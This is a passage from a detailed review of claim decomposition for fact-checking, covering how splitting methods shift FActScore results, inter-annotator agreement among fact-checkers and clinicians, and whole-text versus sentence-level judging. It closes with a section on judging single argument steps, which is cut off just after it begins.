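| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
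| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

PredPatt produced the lowest FActScore by a wide margin, and some of its claims were wrong. It turned a phrase about civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Anyone who saw only the final score would attribute these mistakes to the biographies.

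The prompted methods' averages were much closer together, ranging from 33.0% to 35.3%. The finest prompted method produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, yet both averaged 33.0%, so granularity can change a great deal without changing the average score.

However, the averages don't show that some systems changed rank depending on the splitting method. With the WiCE prompt, InstructGPT scored slightly higher than Alpaca 65B, by 43.2% to 42.8%. With the Russell-style examples, Alpaca 65B led by 44.0% to 40.1%. GPT-4 came first under six of the seven methods but third under PredPatt. Someone choosing between two systems could therefore choose differently depending only on the splitting method.

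Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This is a sensible precaution, but it did little to reduce the differences between the methods' scores. The average scores rose by 2.5 to 4.2 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrank only from 11.2 points to 10.4.

The worked examples in the prompt had more influence than the instruction. The model split the sentence about Nash identically under two prompts with the same examples but different instructions, and using fewer examples made little difference overall. Replacing the splits in the examples with much finer, handwritten ones raised the average from about 33 claims per biography to 43.5. So even when a model does the splitting, how finely it splits depends heavily on how finely the person who wrote the examples split them.

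Because of its DecompScore, the researchers prefer their own method, which uses Russell-style examples, and regard its FActScore as the most reliable. But DecompScore favours long lists. A method could raise its score by stating the same fact twice, because both versions would count as faithful. There is also no answer key that gives the right number of claims for a text. The researchers also checked for completeness and atomicity by hand, but for only two sentences.

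Methods can differ even more than in this experiment. Magomere and colleagues ran two methods with the same language model on single sentences from biographies generated by PerplexityAI. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 10.8 claims per sentence, and VeriScore's produced 2.5. Some of the difference is repetition, as graders found that FActScore's lists almost always repeated at least one fact. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same splitting method. Publishing the list of claims lets readers see what the judges checked.

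### How fact-checkers divide statements

Professional fact-checkers had to decide what counts as one claim long before language models were used to split text. A politician may say in one sentence that unemployment fell, wages rose and a tax cut caused both. A fact-checker can give one verdict on the whole sentence or three on its parts. If the only verdict is "false", readers can't tell whether all three parts were wrong or only the one about the tax cut.

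In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one. They argued that fact-checkers who do this assume facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which leaves no room for genuine political disagreement about them. If they are right, deciding where one fact ends and the next begins also requires interpretation, so two fair-minded people may split the same text differently.

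Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that their premises were flawed and that they had drawn on organisations that did not check facts regularly and consistently, so repeating the selection effects they criticised in fact-checkers. This is a strong objection to any general conclusion about the profession, since inconsistent work by occasional fact-checkers is weak evidence of how regular ones work. A better sample would show how often fact-checkers merge several facts, but not when they should separate them.

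Amazeen also took agreement among fact-checkers as evidence that their fact-checks are accurate. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. He added that she had overlooked the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes. The politician's sentence contains both. Official statistics can settle the claims about unemployment and wages, but economists may disagree about the tax cut, so a fact-checker who merges all three claims has to give one verdict on both kinds.

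## Do people agree on whether a small claim is true?

Two people who check plain factual claims about a person or an event against the same source usually agree on 84% to 96% of them. When claims are vague, the evidence is incomplete, or the rating scale has five or six grades, agreement tends to fall to between 60% and 75%. Even at the higher rates of agreement, many verdicts could be wrong.

### Biographies and breaking news

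The best-known figures come from FActScore, which checked claims in AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. For a tenth of the biographies, Min and colleagues had two freelance fact-checkers label the same claims. All the fact-checkers had passed a two-hour qualification test. The pairs chose the same label for 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Correcting for chance agreement, estimated from the share of each label in the full dataset, gives approximate kappas of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Kappa falls faster than raw agreement because Wikipedia supported most of PerplexityAI's claims, so two people would agree more often by chance.

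A later study of the same kind of text found less agreement. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected AI-written biographies for names shared by several people. The AI systems sometimes merged those people into one. Three freelancers with fact-checking experience labelled the claims. For ten biographies per system, two of them labelled the same claims, about 21 per biography. They agreed on 74.4% of claims from Llama, 85.3% from Tulu and 84.2% from ChatGPT.

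An extra step in this task may explain part of the gap. Before judging any claims, the freelancers had to decide how many people a biography described and match each person to a Wikipedia page. For Llama and Tulu, in one biography out of ten, they disagreed about the number of people. Choosing a different page can also change the verdict on many claims. The freelancers spent only three to five minutes on each biography, or about 9 to 14 seconds per claim.

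The 84.2% agreement on ChatGPT's claims is about what chance would produce. The freelancers labelled about 92% of those claims as supported, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore close to zero for ChatGPT, compared with roughly 0.5 for Tulu and 0.25 for Llama. These estimates are rough because the label shares come from 100 biographies per system and the agreement figures from only ten.

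For breaking news, agreement was about as high as for the FActScore biographies. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split rumours from Twitter into 1,169 small claims. Three PhD students in computer science labelled the claims true, false or unverified, using news articles published within two days of each event. Bennett's S was 0.81 on the 300 claims that more than one student labelled. With three labels, that is raw agreement of 1/3 + 0.81 × 2/3, or about 87%. In the whole dataset, 57.7% of claims were true, 34.1% unverified and 8.3% false. Chance agreement at those rates is about 46%, which gives a kappa of about 0.77. This is weak evidence about false claims, because at those rates only about 25 of the 300 would be false.

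The students had instructions to label a claim "unverified" if the articles contradicted each other or didn't mention it, which probably helped them agree. In one worked example, an article reported that most protesters stayed calm but some clashed with police, and the claim "The protests were peaceful" was labelled unverified. Without that example, some students might have called the claim true and others false. A rule like this makes verdicts more uniform without settling how calm a protest has to be to count as peaceful.

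The students agreed much less about the evidence than about the verdicts. They highlighted the passages that justified each verdict, and Akhter and colleagues compared their selections. For each pair of students, the average BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, was 0.40 to 0.48. The average BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, was 0.49 to 0.56. Both scores would be 1 if the students had highlighted identical text.

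Walden and colleagues found a similar overlap when three of the researchers checked 160 claims from Wikipedia against the cited sources. Two of them judged each claim and chose up to three sentences as evidence. The sentences they chose overlapped by 53.8 on a scale where 100 means identical selections.

Two judges can choose different evidence for the same claim and both be right. One of the rumours was that a Germanwings jet had crashed in southern France, and several passages in the articles confirmed this, so a student could have picked any of them. But two people may accept a claim for different reasons, one of which is bad, and counting matching verdicts would not reveal this.

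### Medical notes, books and search questions

Some claims require professional training to judge. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan et al., 2025) had 25 clinicians check summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, taking almost two and a half minutes per verdict on average. They agreed on 88.5% of the small claims from AI-written summaries but only 73.3% of those from summaries by the patients' own clinicians. The patients' clinicians had also drawn on bedside conversations and notes from other wards, which weren't in the available records, so many of their claims had no clear support there and the judges had to choose between "not supported" and "not addressed".

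Agreement was far lower, at 31% to 34%, on the statements that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". That is about what chance would produce. Much of this drop comes from selecting the statements this way. Suppose three judges check 1,000 true claims and each wrongly rejects a different 20. Any two of them agree on 96% of all the claims, but on only 33% of the 60 that somebody rejected, because within those 60 they agree only on the 20 that the third judge rejected.

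But the three clinicians also rarely all agreed that a statement was "not supported". They each chose a different label for 478 statements. Combined with the low agreement, this implies that all three chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the statements that any of them gave that label. Some of those who disagreed will have chosen "not addressed", which also withholds support.

Books are difficult to use as evidence because judges can't reread one for every claim. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired people who had already read the books to check AI-written summaries of them. For two of the 26 books, a second reader also judged some of the claims, 115 in total. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of these, with a kappa of 0.62, which implies that they would have agreed on about 77% by chance.

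Kim and colleagues also tested whether readers agreed with themselves. Each reader checked five summaries of the same book, and the first and last sometimes made the same claim in different words. There were 46 such pairs across five books, and the readers gave both versions the same label every time. If readers had been as inconsistent with themselves as they were with each other, they would have labeled the two versions differently in about four pairs. This suggests that readers disagreed with each other because they understood the book differently rather than because of random slips, although some may have remembered their earlier answers.

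Agreement was lower still for claims based on questions typed into a search engine. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rewrite such questions as claims, for example "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Other workers read part of a Wikipedia article and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Fleiss' kappa was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for article introductions, where relevant information was easier to find. The workers spent a median of 23 seconds per paragraph, so haste may also have lowered agreement.

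Most of these disagreements were about whether a passage counted as evidence at all. For 20,366 passages, some workers said the passage supported the claim and others said it neither supported nor refuted it. For another 10,778, some said the passage refuted the claim and others said it did neither. Some workers chose "supported" and others "refuted" for only 6,248 passages.

### Professional fact-checkers

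Professional fact-checkers also disagree, especially about statements that are partly true. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the ratings that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker gave to the same statements by politicians. According to The Washington Stand, an American opinion site, the two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49 of 77 statements on a five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.47. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52.

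Lim found that the two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods. They agreed much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range, and Lim suggests that politicians sometimes use ambiguous language on purpose. The scale also lowers measured agreement, because the ordinary version of Cohen's kappa treats "False" and "Mostly False" as a complete disagreement.

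Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used an automatic method to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. They attributed 98 differences to the rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus and 57 to small differences between the claims. Nearly all the rest arose because the claims were checked at different times.

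Differences between rating scales are harmless, but fact-checkers who focus on different things may disagree about what the claim means. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both noted that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had increased. If this were one of the small claims in a larger argument, an aggregation rule that gives partial credit would score the argument differently depending on which organisation had judged the claim.

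The table below collects the figures. The symbol ≈ marks estimates based on the published label shares and averages.

| Study | Text | Judges | Evidence | Claims | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | AI-written biographies | Two freelance fact-checkers | English Wikipedia | ≈1,700 | 96%, 90%, 88% | Kappa ≈0.93, 0.82, 0.73 |
| Chiang and Lee | AI-written biographies for shared names | Two of three freelancers | Wikipedia pages of people with that name | ≈630 | 74.4%, 85.3%, 84.2% | Kappa ≈0.25, 0.5, 0 |
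| Akhter and colleagues | Rumours on Twitter | PhD students in computer science | Early news articles | 300 | ≈87% | S = 0.81, kappa ≈0.77 |
| Chung and colleagues | Hospital summaries by AI and by clinicians | Three clinicians | Patient records | 9,108 | 88.5% (AI), 73.3% (clinicians) | Gwet's AC1 = 0.88, 0.64 |
| Kim and colleagues | AI-written book summaries | Two readers | The whole book | 115 | 91.3% | Kappa = 0.62 |
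| Walden and colleagues | Wikipedia articles about people | Two of three researchers | Cited sources | 160 | Not reported | Krippendorff's alpha = 0.54 |
| Thorne and colleagues | Claims based on search questions | Two to five crowd workers | Part of a Wikipedia article | About 100,000 claim-passage pairs | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa = 0.36 |
| Lim | Statements by politicians | Two fact-checking organisations | Their own research | 77 | 64% | Kappa = 0.47 |
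| Lee and colleagues | Claims in circulation | Two fact-checking organisations | Their own research | 749 | 69.6% | Not reported |

Walden and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha because their judges rated support on a scale from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a label. Alpha also corrects for chance, and it can count close ratings as partial agreement. The rows differ in the number of labels, the difficulty of the claims and the time judges spent, so the table can't show how much each factor affects agreement.

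### Why judges disagree

Min and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements about the biographies by cause. Judging from the percentages, the sample seems to have contained only 19 cases, so the percentages are rough.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations of a fact | 21% | "Chadwick Boseman was a producer", when he had produced one music video |
| Subjective wording | 21% | Boseman "became an African American pioneer" |
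| Mistake by an annotator | 21% | A cricketer's batting hand, which appears in a table on another page |
| Inference from the source | 16% | A player "has since become" a team member, when the source confirms only that he is one |
| How strictly to judge | 11% | A debut "in March 2018", when the source dates only the call-up to that month |
| Inconsistency within Wikipedia | 5% | An ambassador who took office in either 2008 or 2009 |
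| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso |

About 70% of these disagreements came from claims on which careful people could reasonably differ. Splitting the claims further wouldn't resolve most of them. "Chadwick Boseman was a producer" can't usefully be split, and people disagree about whether one music video is enough to make someone a producer. Likewise, if Dana's friend says that the Mill Road flat is near the station, two judges with the same map may disagree about whether a twelve-minute walk counts as near. Changing the claim to "The flat is within one kilometre of the station" would make it easier to judge, but would also change what the friend said.

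Missing details can have the same effect as vague words. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that the legal drinking age is 18, which is true in the UK and false in the US. For 15% of their claims, one part of a Wikipedia article supported the claim and another refuted it. They attribute these conflicts to claims whose truth depends on context, such as place or time.

Readers in the book study said broad claims were also hard to judge because it was difficult to choose evidence for them. One could easily decide whether "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but sometimes struggled to find a quotation that proved such claims, because the themes were mostly implicit. Another said that some sentences were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted. Readers also found partly true claims difficult. When Kim and colleagues later tested automatic checkers,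 they left out claims labelled as partly supported because those labels were more subjective.

Evidence can also be missing, or make sense only to someone who knows the subject. Wang and colleagues gave annotators five search results for each of 661 claims from ChatGPT's answers. These settled 439 claims, but the annotators had to search further for the other 222. Of those, 125 were true claims that required specialist knowledge or concerned a country, region, company or person that few outsiders know well. As with the splits, the annotators settled disagreements by discussion and discarded cases that a third person couldn't help resolve, so the finished dataset shows less uncertainty than their first verdicts did.

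### When judges agree and are wrong

The high agreement on FActScore's biographies didn't guarantee that the labels were correct. Wei and colleagues ran SAFE, their automatic checker, on about 16,000 claims that people had labelled for FActScore, and it gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then picked 100 of the disagreements at random and checked those claims themselves using Google Search. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the human in 19, and judged both labels wrong in the other five.

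If that sample is typical, the human label was wrong for 81% of the disputed claims, and these errors affect about 23% of all the claims. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they disagreed on only about 9%, so less than half of the errors can be on claims where annotators disagree. On the rest, a second annotator would usually have made the same mistake.

Part of the difference arises because the original annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, while Wei and colleagues searched the whole web. An annotator who correctly found no support in Wikipedia would appear to be wrong if another site confirmed the claim. Min and colleagues had searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three, so the wider search probably explains only a small part of the 23%. A greater concern is that SAFE's developers were judging their own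 program, and on only 100 cases. Outside judges might have sided with the human annotators more often.

Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict because their source is wrong. Chung and colleagues asked clinicians to treat patient records as the truth, although these sometimes contain misdiagnoses and outdated notes copied forward. Akhter and colleagues' students relied on articles from the first two days after an event, when reporters may still have been repeating the same early error. In Min and colleagues' data, the title of a Wikipedia page calls Gerhard Fischer an inventor, but according to its text, Alexander Graham Bell invented the metal detector about fifty years before Fischer patented his. Two annotators who read only the title would have agreed that Fischer invented it.

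Using the majority verdict as the right answer can hide disagreement between people. Chung and colleagues compared an automatic checker with the majority verdict of clinicians, bringing in more doctors when there was no majority. On small claims from AI-written summaries, the checker matched the majority verdict 88.8% of the time, while any two clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the checker performed as well as an individual clinician.

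But agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person. In a two-to-one vote, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Pairwise agreement of 88.5% implies that the average clinician matched the majority on about 94% of claims, well above the checker's 88.8%. This doesn't prove that the clinicians were better than the checker, because their own votes helped decide the majority. Neither figure measures accuracy, since the majority may have been wrong.

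Walden and colleagues similarly used human agreement to choose an automatic judge. When they added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to those of the three researchers, alpha rose from 0.54 to 0.65, and they then used the model to label the full dataset. They had adjusted the model's instructions on the same 160 claims, which would tend to raise alpha. Even without that adjustment, a higher alpha would show only that the model judged claims much as the researchers did, including any mistakes they shared. Testing the model's accuracy would require an answer key, such as Huang and colleagues' planted errors.

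## Are people more reliable on the pieces than on the whole?

People usually agree more when they judge a text's factual claims one at a time than when they rate the whole text. It is less clear whether they also find more errors. On some questions, such as whether an answer is relevant, splitting the text makes them agree less. The best evidence comes from studies that try both methods on the same texts, because high agreement on small claims doesn't show that splitting helps if people judge whole texts just as well.

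### Whole summaries and single clauses

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 44 in which people had judged the summaries. The judges rated each summary as a whole in 37 of these papers and judged smaller units in six. Only 12 of the 44 papers reported how much the judges agreed.

The researchers then compared the two methods on 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Some judges rated how faithful each summary was as a whole, meaning how closely it kept to what the source stated or clearly implied. Other judges saw one highlighted clause at a time and decided whether the source supported it. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that a judge found supported. Three people judged each summary under each method.

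The table shows how much the three judges' scores for the same summary typically varied, measured as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale. In the third row, the researchers had stopped the AI systems from copying long phrases from the source.

| Summaries | Rated whole | Judged clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
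| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging many verdicts, which brings scores closer together even when judges disagree about individual clauses. If judges accepted each clause with 80% probability, without reading anything, their scores on a 25-clause summary would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points, about the same as in the experiment.

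The real judges agreed more often than they would have by guessing. All three gave the same verdict on 82% of the clauses about stories (Fleiss' kappa 0.74) and 74% of those about biomedical papers (0.53). But the fall from 14.0 to 7.8 is a poor measure of how much splitting helped them agree. The two methods also used different people and scales, and only the clause judges saw automatic highlights in the source.

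Both methods ranked human-written summaries first and the two AI systems in the same order, on the stories and on the biomedical summaries with limited copying. Each ranking had only three sources of summaries, so this is a modest test, but it suggests that whole ratings were noisy rather than misleading. Someone comparing AI systems can reduce the noise by rating more summaries, but this isn't possible when checking a single argument, so the noise matters more there.

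Krishna and colleagues also tested whether judges could save time by checking only some of the clauses. Scores from a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the spread between judges grew by 30 to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, the spread was larger when judges checked 30% of the clauses or fewer than when they rated the summary as a whole.

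Checking a random sample of claims is useful for estimating how much of a text is faithful, but bad for finding a single fault. If one claim in an argument is false, a judge who checks a random half of the claims will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues warn of a similar problem with summaries that have very few errors.

In a smaller test of accuracy, the researchers planted wrong names and negations in 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Judges without highlights judged 93% of the clauses correctly. But the researchers had hired only clause judges who scored at least 85% on a similar test. They didn't run a matching test on whole summaries, so the result can't show whether splitting made anyone more accurate.

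### Correctness and relevance

In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by AI systems, with three physicians rating each answer. The same physicians rated answers as a whole and sentence by sentence, with each sentence highlighted inside the full answer. Agreement is measured by Randolph's kappa, which extends Bennett's S to more than two judges. The ranges cover two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

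| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Like Bennett's S, this kappa can be high because judges accept nearly everything, so the figures for correctness may overstate how reliable both methods are. The drop for relevance is too large to dismiss. A physician can usually judge whether a sentence is correct from the sentence and general medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. In a survey afterwards, the physicians said that rating sentences let them be more accurate but was harder when context mattered.

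Judging whether a claim helps establish a conclusion is more like judging relevance than judging correctness. Splitting an argument into small claims may therefore help people judge the leaves of the claim tree without helping them judge the steps between claims.

Small questions can also make judges less likely to reward qualities they weren't asked about. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split human-written summaries of news articles into small facts and asked crowd workers whether each fact appeared in an AI-written summary. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries against the human-written ones on a five-point scale, it was 0.27. Both tasks tested whether a summary covered the right content, not whether it was true.

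Ratings of whole summaries also depended heavily on taste. Workers rated some summaries without seeing the article, and others on how well they covered it. Across the 12 AI systems, average scores from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93, and both sets of scores rose with summary length. Judges who give an argument a single score might likewise favor long, fluent ones.

### Do people overlook one bad sentence?

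People who judge a whole text may also apply a looser standard than they are supposed to. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often accept summaries that are only mostly faithful.

Testing this requires a label for each sentence, which the datasets didn't include, so the researchers had five language models label every sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if it didn't. They then combined each summary's labels by taking the minimum and the average. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence is supported, which matches the strict definition, while the average gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and an average of 0.67. Finally, the researchers measured which correlated better with the dataset's label for the whole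 summary.

If the models made no mistakes and people followed the strict definition, the minimum would match the human label every time, for a correlation of 1. The average would do worse, because it distinguishes between one bad sentence and three, while the strict label is the same for both. For summaries of $M$ sentences, each with an independent probability $p$ of being supported, its correlation would be:

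$$\rho_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}(1-p)}{1-p^M}}$$

This is about 0.89 for three sentences that each have an 80% chance of being supported. So if the average does at least as well as the minimum, the labels probably didn't follow the strict definition.

However, the models' own mistakes could produce the same result. Wrongly rejecting one sentence changes a minimum from 1 to 0, but lowers a three-sentence average only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes the test could tolerate. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on the AggreFact-CNN dataset, 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and anything below 50% on DiverSumm and HaluEval. The researchers labelled the sentences in 25 summaries from each dataset by hand and estimated that the models erred on 10% to 29% of sentences, below the limit in every case.

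They also looked for summaries that were labelled faithful in the dataset but had at least one sentence that all five models rejected. They checked those sentences in up to 25 summaries per dataset.

| Dataset | Summaries | Models for which the average fitted better | "Faithful" summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
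| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are mixed on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, and most of the differences are small. But a small difference doesn't prove that the labels are strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 even though 60% of the labels came from a lenient rule that accepted any summary with at least half its sentences supported.

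The manual review is easier to interpret. The researchers confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as errors, so some summaries labeled positive do contain mistakes. One summary put Barcelona six points ahead, when the source said their manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were leftover website text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which is unlikely to mislead a reader. The review was also small, and the researchers did it themselves. It covered only sentences that all five models had rejected, so it can't show how common hidden errors are.

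The evidence that people average is weaker than the table suggests, partly because models judged the sentences in place of people. The models were instructed to reject a sentence when in doubt, but the calculation assumes that they err equally often in both directions. Extra rejections would hurt the minimum more than the average. On AggreFact-CNN, the margin of error for every model's error rate also extends above the limit.

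The two datasets with the most consistent results are also poor evidence about human judges. Nobody rated the HaluEval summaries. Its creators treated existing news summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write versions with errors, so the labels can't be the result of lenient reading. On AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. Of the remaining summaries, only 4% mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and only mixed summaries can show whether a label follows the minimum or the average. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that summaries labelled "faithful" can contain errors, but much less evidence that judging whole texts causes the mislabelling.

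They found a similar pattern within single sentences, using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence. A language model split 10,270 sentences into about five atomic claims each, and the average fitted the human labels better in all ten comparisons. The researchers then reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all five models rejected some claim, and confirmed an error in nine. One summary said that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source reported only that the ayes had it. People can therefore miss an error even within a single sentence, although the models' objections did not hold up in the other 11 cases.

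### High agreement and missed errors

Splitting a text into pieces can produce very high agreement among judges who still miss many errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of checking 96 AI-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. In the first, three freelancers judged each summary sentence by sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed disagreements until they settled on a verdict. In the third, three other freelancers judged each summary as a whole after considering possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

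The researchers combined the results into an answer key with 60 flawed summaries. They accepted every error found by the first two methods and removed false alarms from the third.

| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Flawed summaries found | Sound summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Researchers, whole summary | 0.27 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
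| Freelancers, whole summary with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 50 of 60 | 15 of 36 |

The sentence judges had by far the highest agreement and found the fewest flawed summaries. The zeros in the last column mean little, because the answer key counted every rejection by those two methods as correct. The key also leaves out any error that all three methods missed, so the real detection rates may be lower.

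The researchers may have done better because they were experienced, motivated and able to talk to each other, rather than because they read whole summaries. Before their discussions, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. An earlier trial offers a fairer comparison. Four freelancers from the same hiring platform judged whole summaries without help and accepted 64%, almost exactly the same share as the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence. Four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97%. The choice of judges therefore affected the acceptance rate far more than splitting the summaries did, although the two groups of freelancers may have accepted different summaries.

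The sentence judges also found two flawed summaries that both other methods missed, the researchers found four, and the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions found six. One of those six summaries said that the same man had rejected and insulted the main character, when the insult came from his husband. GPT-4's suggestions helped people notice such details but also led them to accept false objections. Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several methods and groups of judges, which would also make sense for an argument in which one missed error could overturn the conclusion.

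### Overall and itemised ratings in psychology

Psychologists have studied a related choice, between one overall rating and separate ratings of several qualities. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) compared the two in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, after the US National Institutes of Health refused to adopt itemised ratings for research proposals, arguing that nobody had tested them on scientific material. People at scientific conventions gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria.

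Itemised ratings were more consistent between raters in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. Itemised ratings were also more consistent for posters, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In a later study, *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) collected overall and itemised ratings of colleges and job applicants. They also asked participants to choose between pairs, to see which kind of rating better matched those choices. Itemised ratings of colleges matched better when participants evaluated ten colleges, but not when they evaluated 60. Participants preferred giving overall ratings in all three experiments, even though itemised ratings generally performed better statistically.

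Some researchers think itemising can make judgements worse. Sadler, who studies university grading, argues that scoring work against criteria fixed in advance has weak theoretical support and often leads to unsound judgements. He contrasts this with judging the work as a whole first and then explaining the judgement. People who judge an argument from a fixed list of claims run a similar risk, because the list may leave out the argument's main weakness.

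These studies apply only loosely to claim trees. Someone who rates a talk for clarity and originality still hears the whole talk, but someone who judges a leaf claim may see very little of the argument.

### The cost in time

Judging the pieces can take longer than judging the whole if each judge still has to read the whole text. Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study spent an average of 239 seconds rating a whole answer and 460 seconds rating up to six of its sentences. Ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of six and took about half as long, roughly the same time as rating the whole answer. Like LongEval's half-samples, rating fewer sentences saves time on an overall score but leaves some sentences unchecked.

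Even an overall verdict can be slow when the texts are long. Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) took 45 to 50 minutes on average to read and rank a set of three AI-written research reports. The itemised judgements involved marking irrelevant passages in each report, rating how well it covered the subject, and checking five to eight of its central claims against the cited evidence.

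Dividing the pieces among many judges could also take more time in total, because each judge would have to get to know the source from the beginning. In Krishna and colleagues' test without highlights, judges took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses in a summary but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they got to know the source as they worked. Almost all the clause judges who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source first.

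Splitting can save a lot of time when it also divides up the reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), people judged summaries of short passages, then summaries built from those summaries, up to a summary of the whole book. The researchers estimated that each judgement would otherwise have taken over 50 times as long, because the judge would have had to read the entire book. People judging the higher levels had to rely on the summaries below them, which sometimes left out important details.

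If one person can read the whole text, splitting it into claims can therefore double the checking time, but it can also bring closer agreement about facts and show which claims failed. The extra time may be worthwhile when a single false claim matters. If the text is too long for anyone to read in full, splitting can make checking feasible, but only if people can judge a piece without reading the rest.

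## Can people judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest?

People can judge a single step to some extent, but not reliably. In the most direct test, which Ought reported in January 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Together the judges could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but they disagreed widely about the same step and often failed to notice that evidence was missing.

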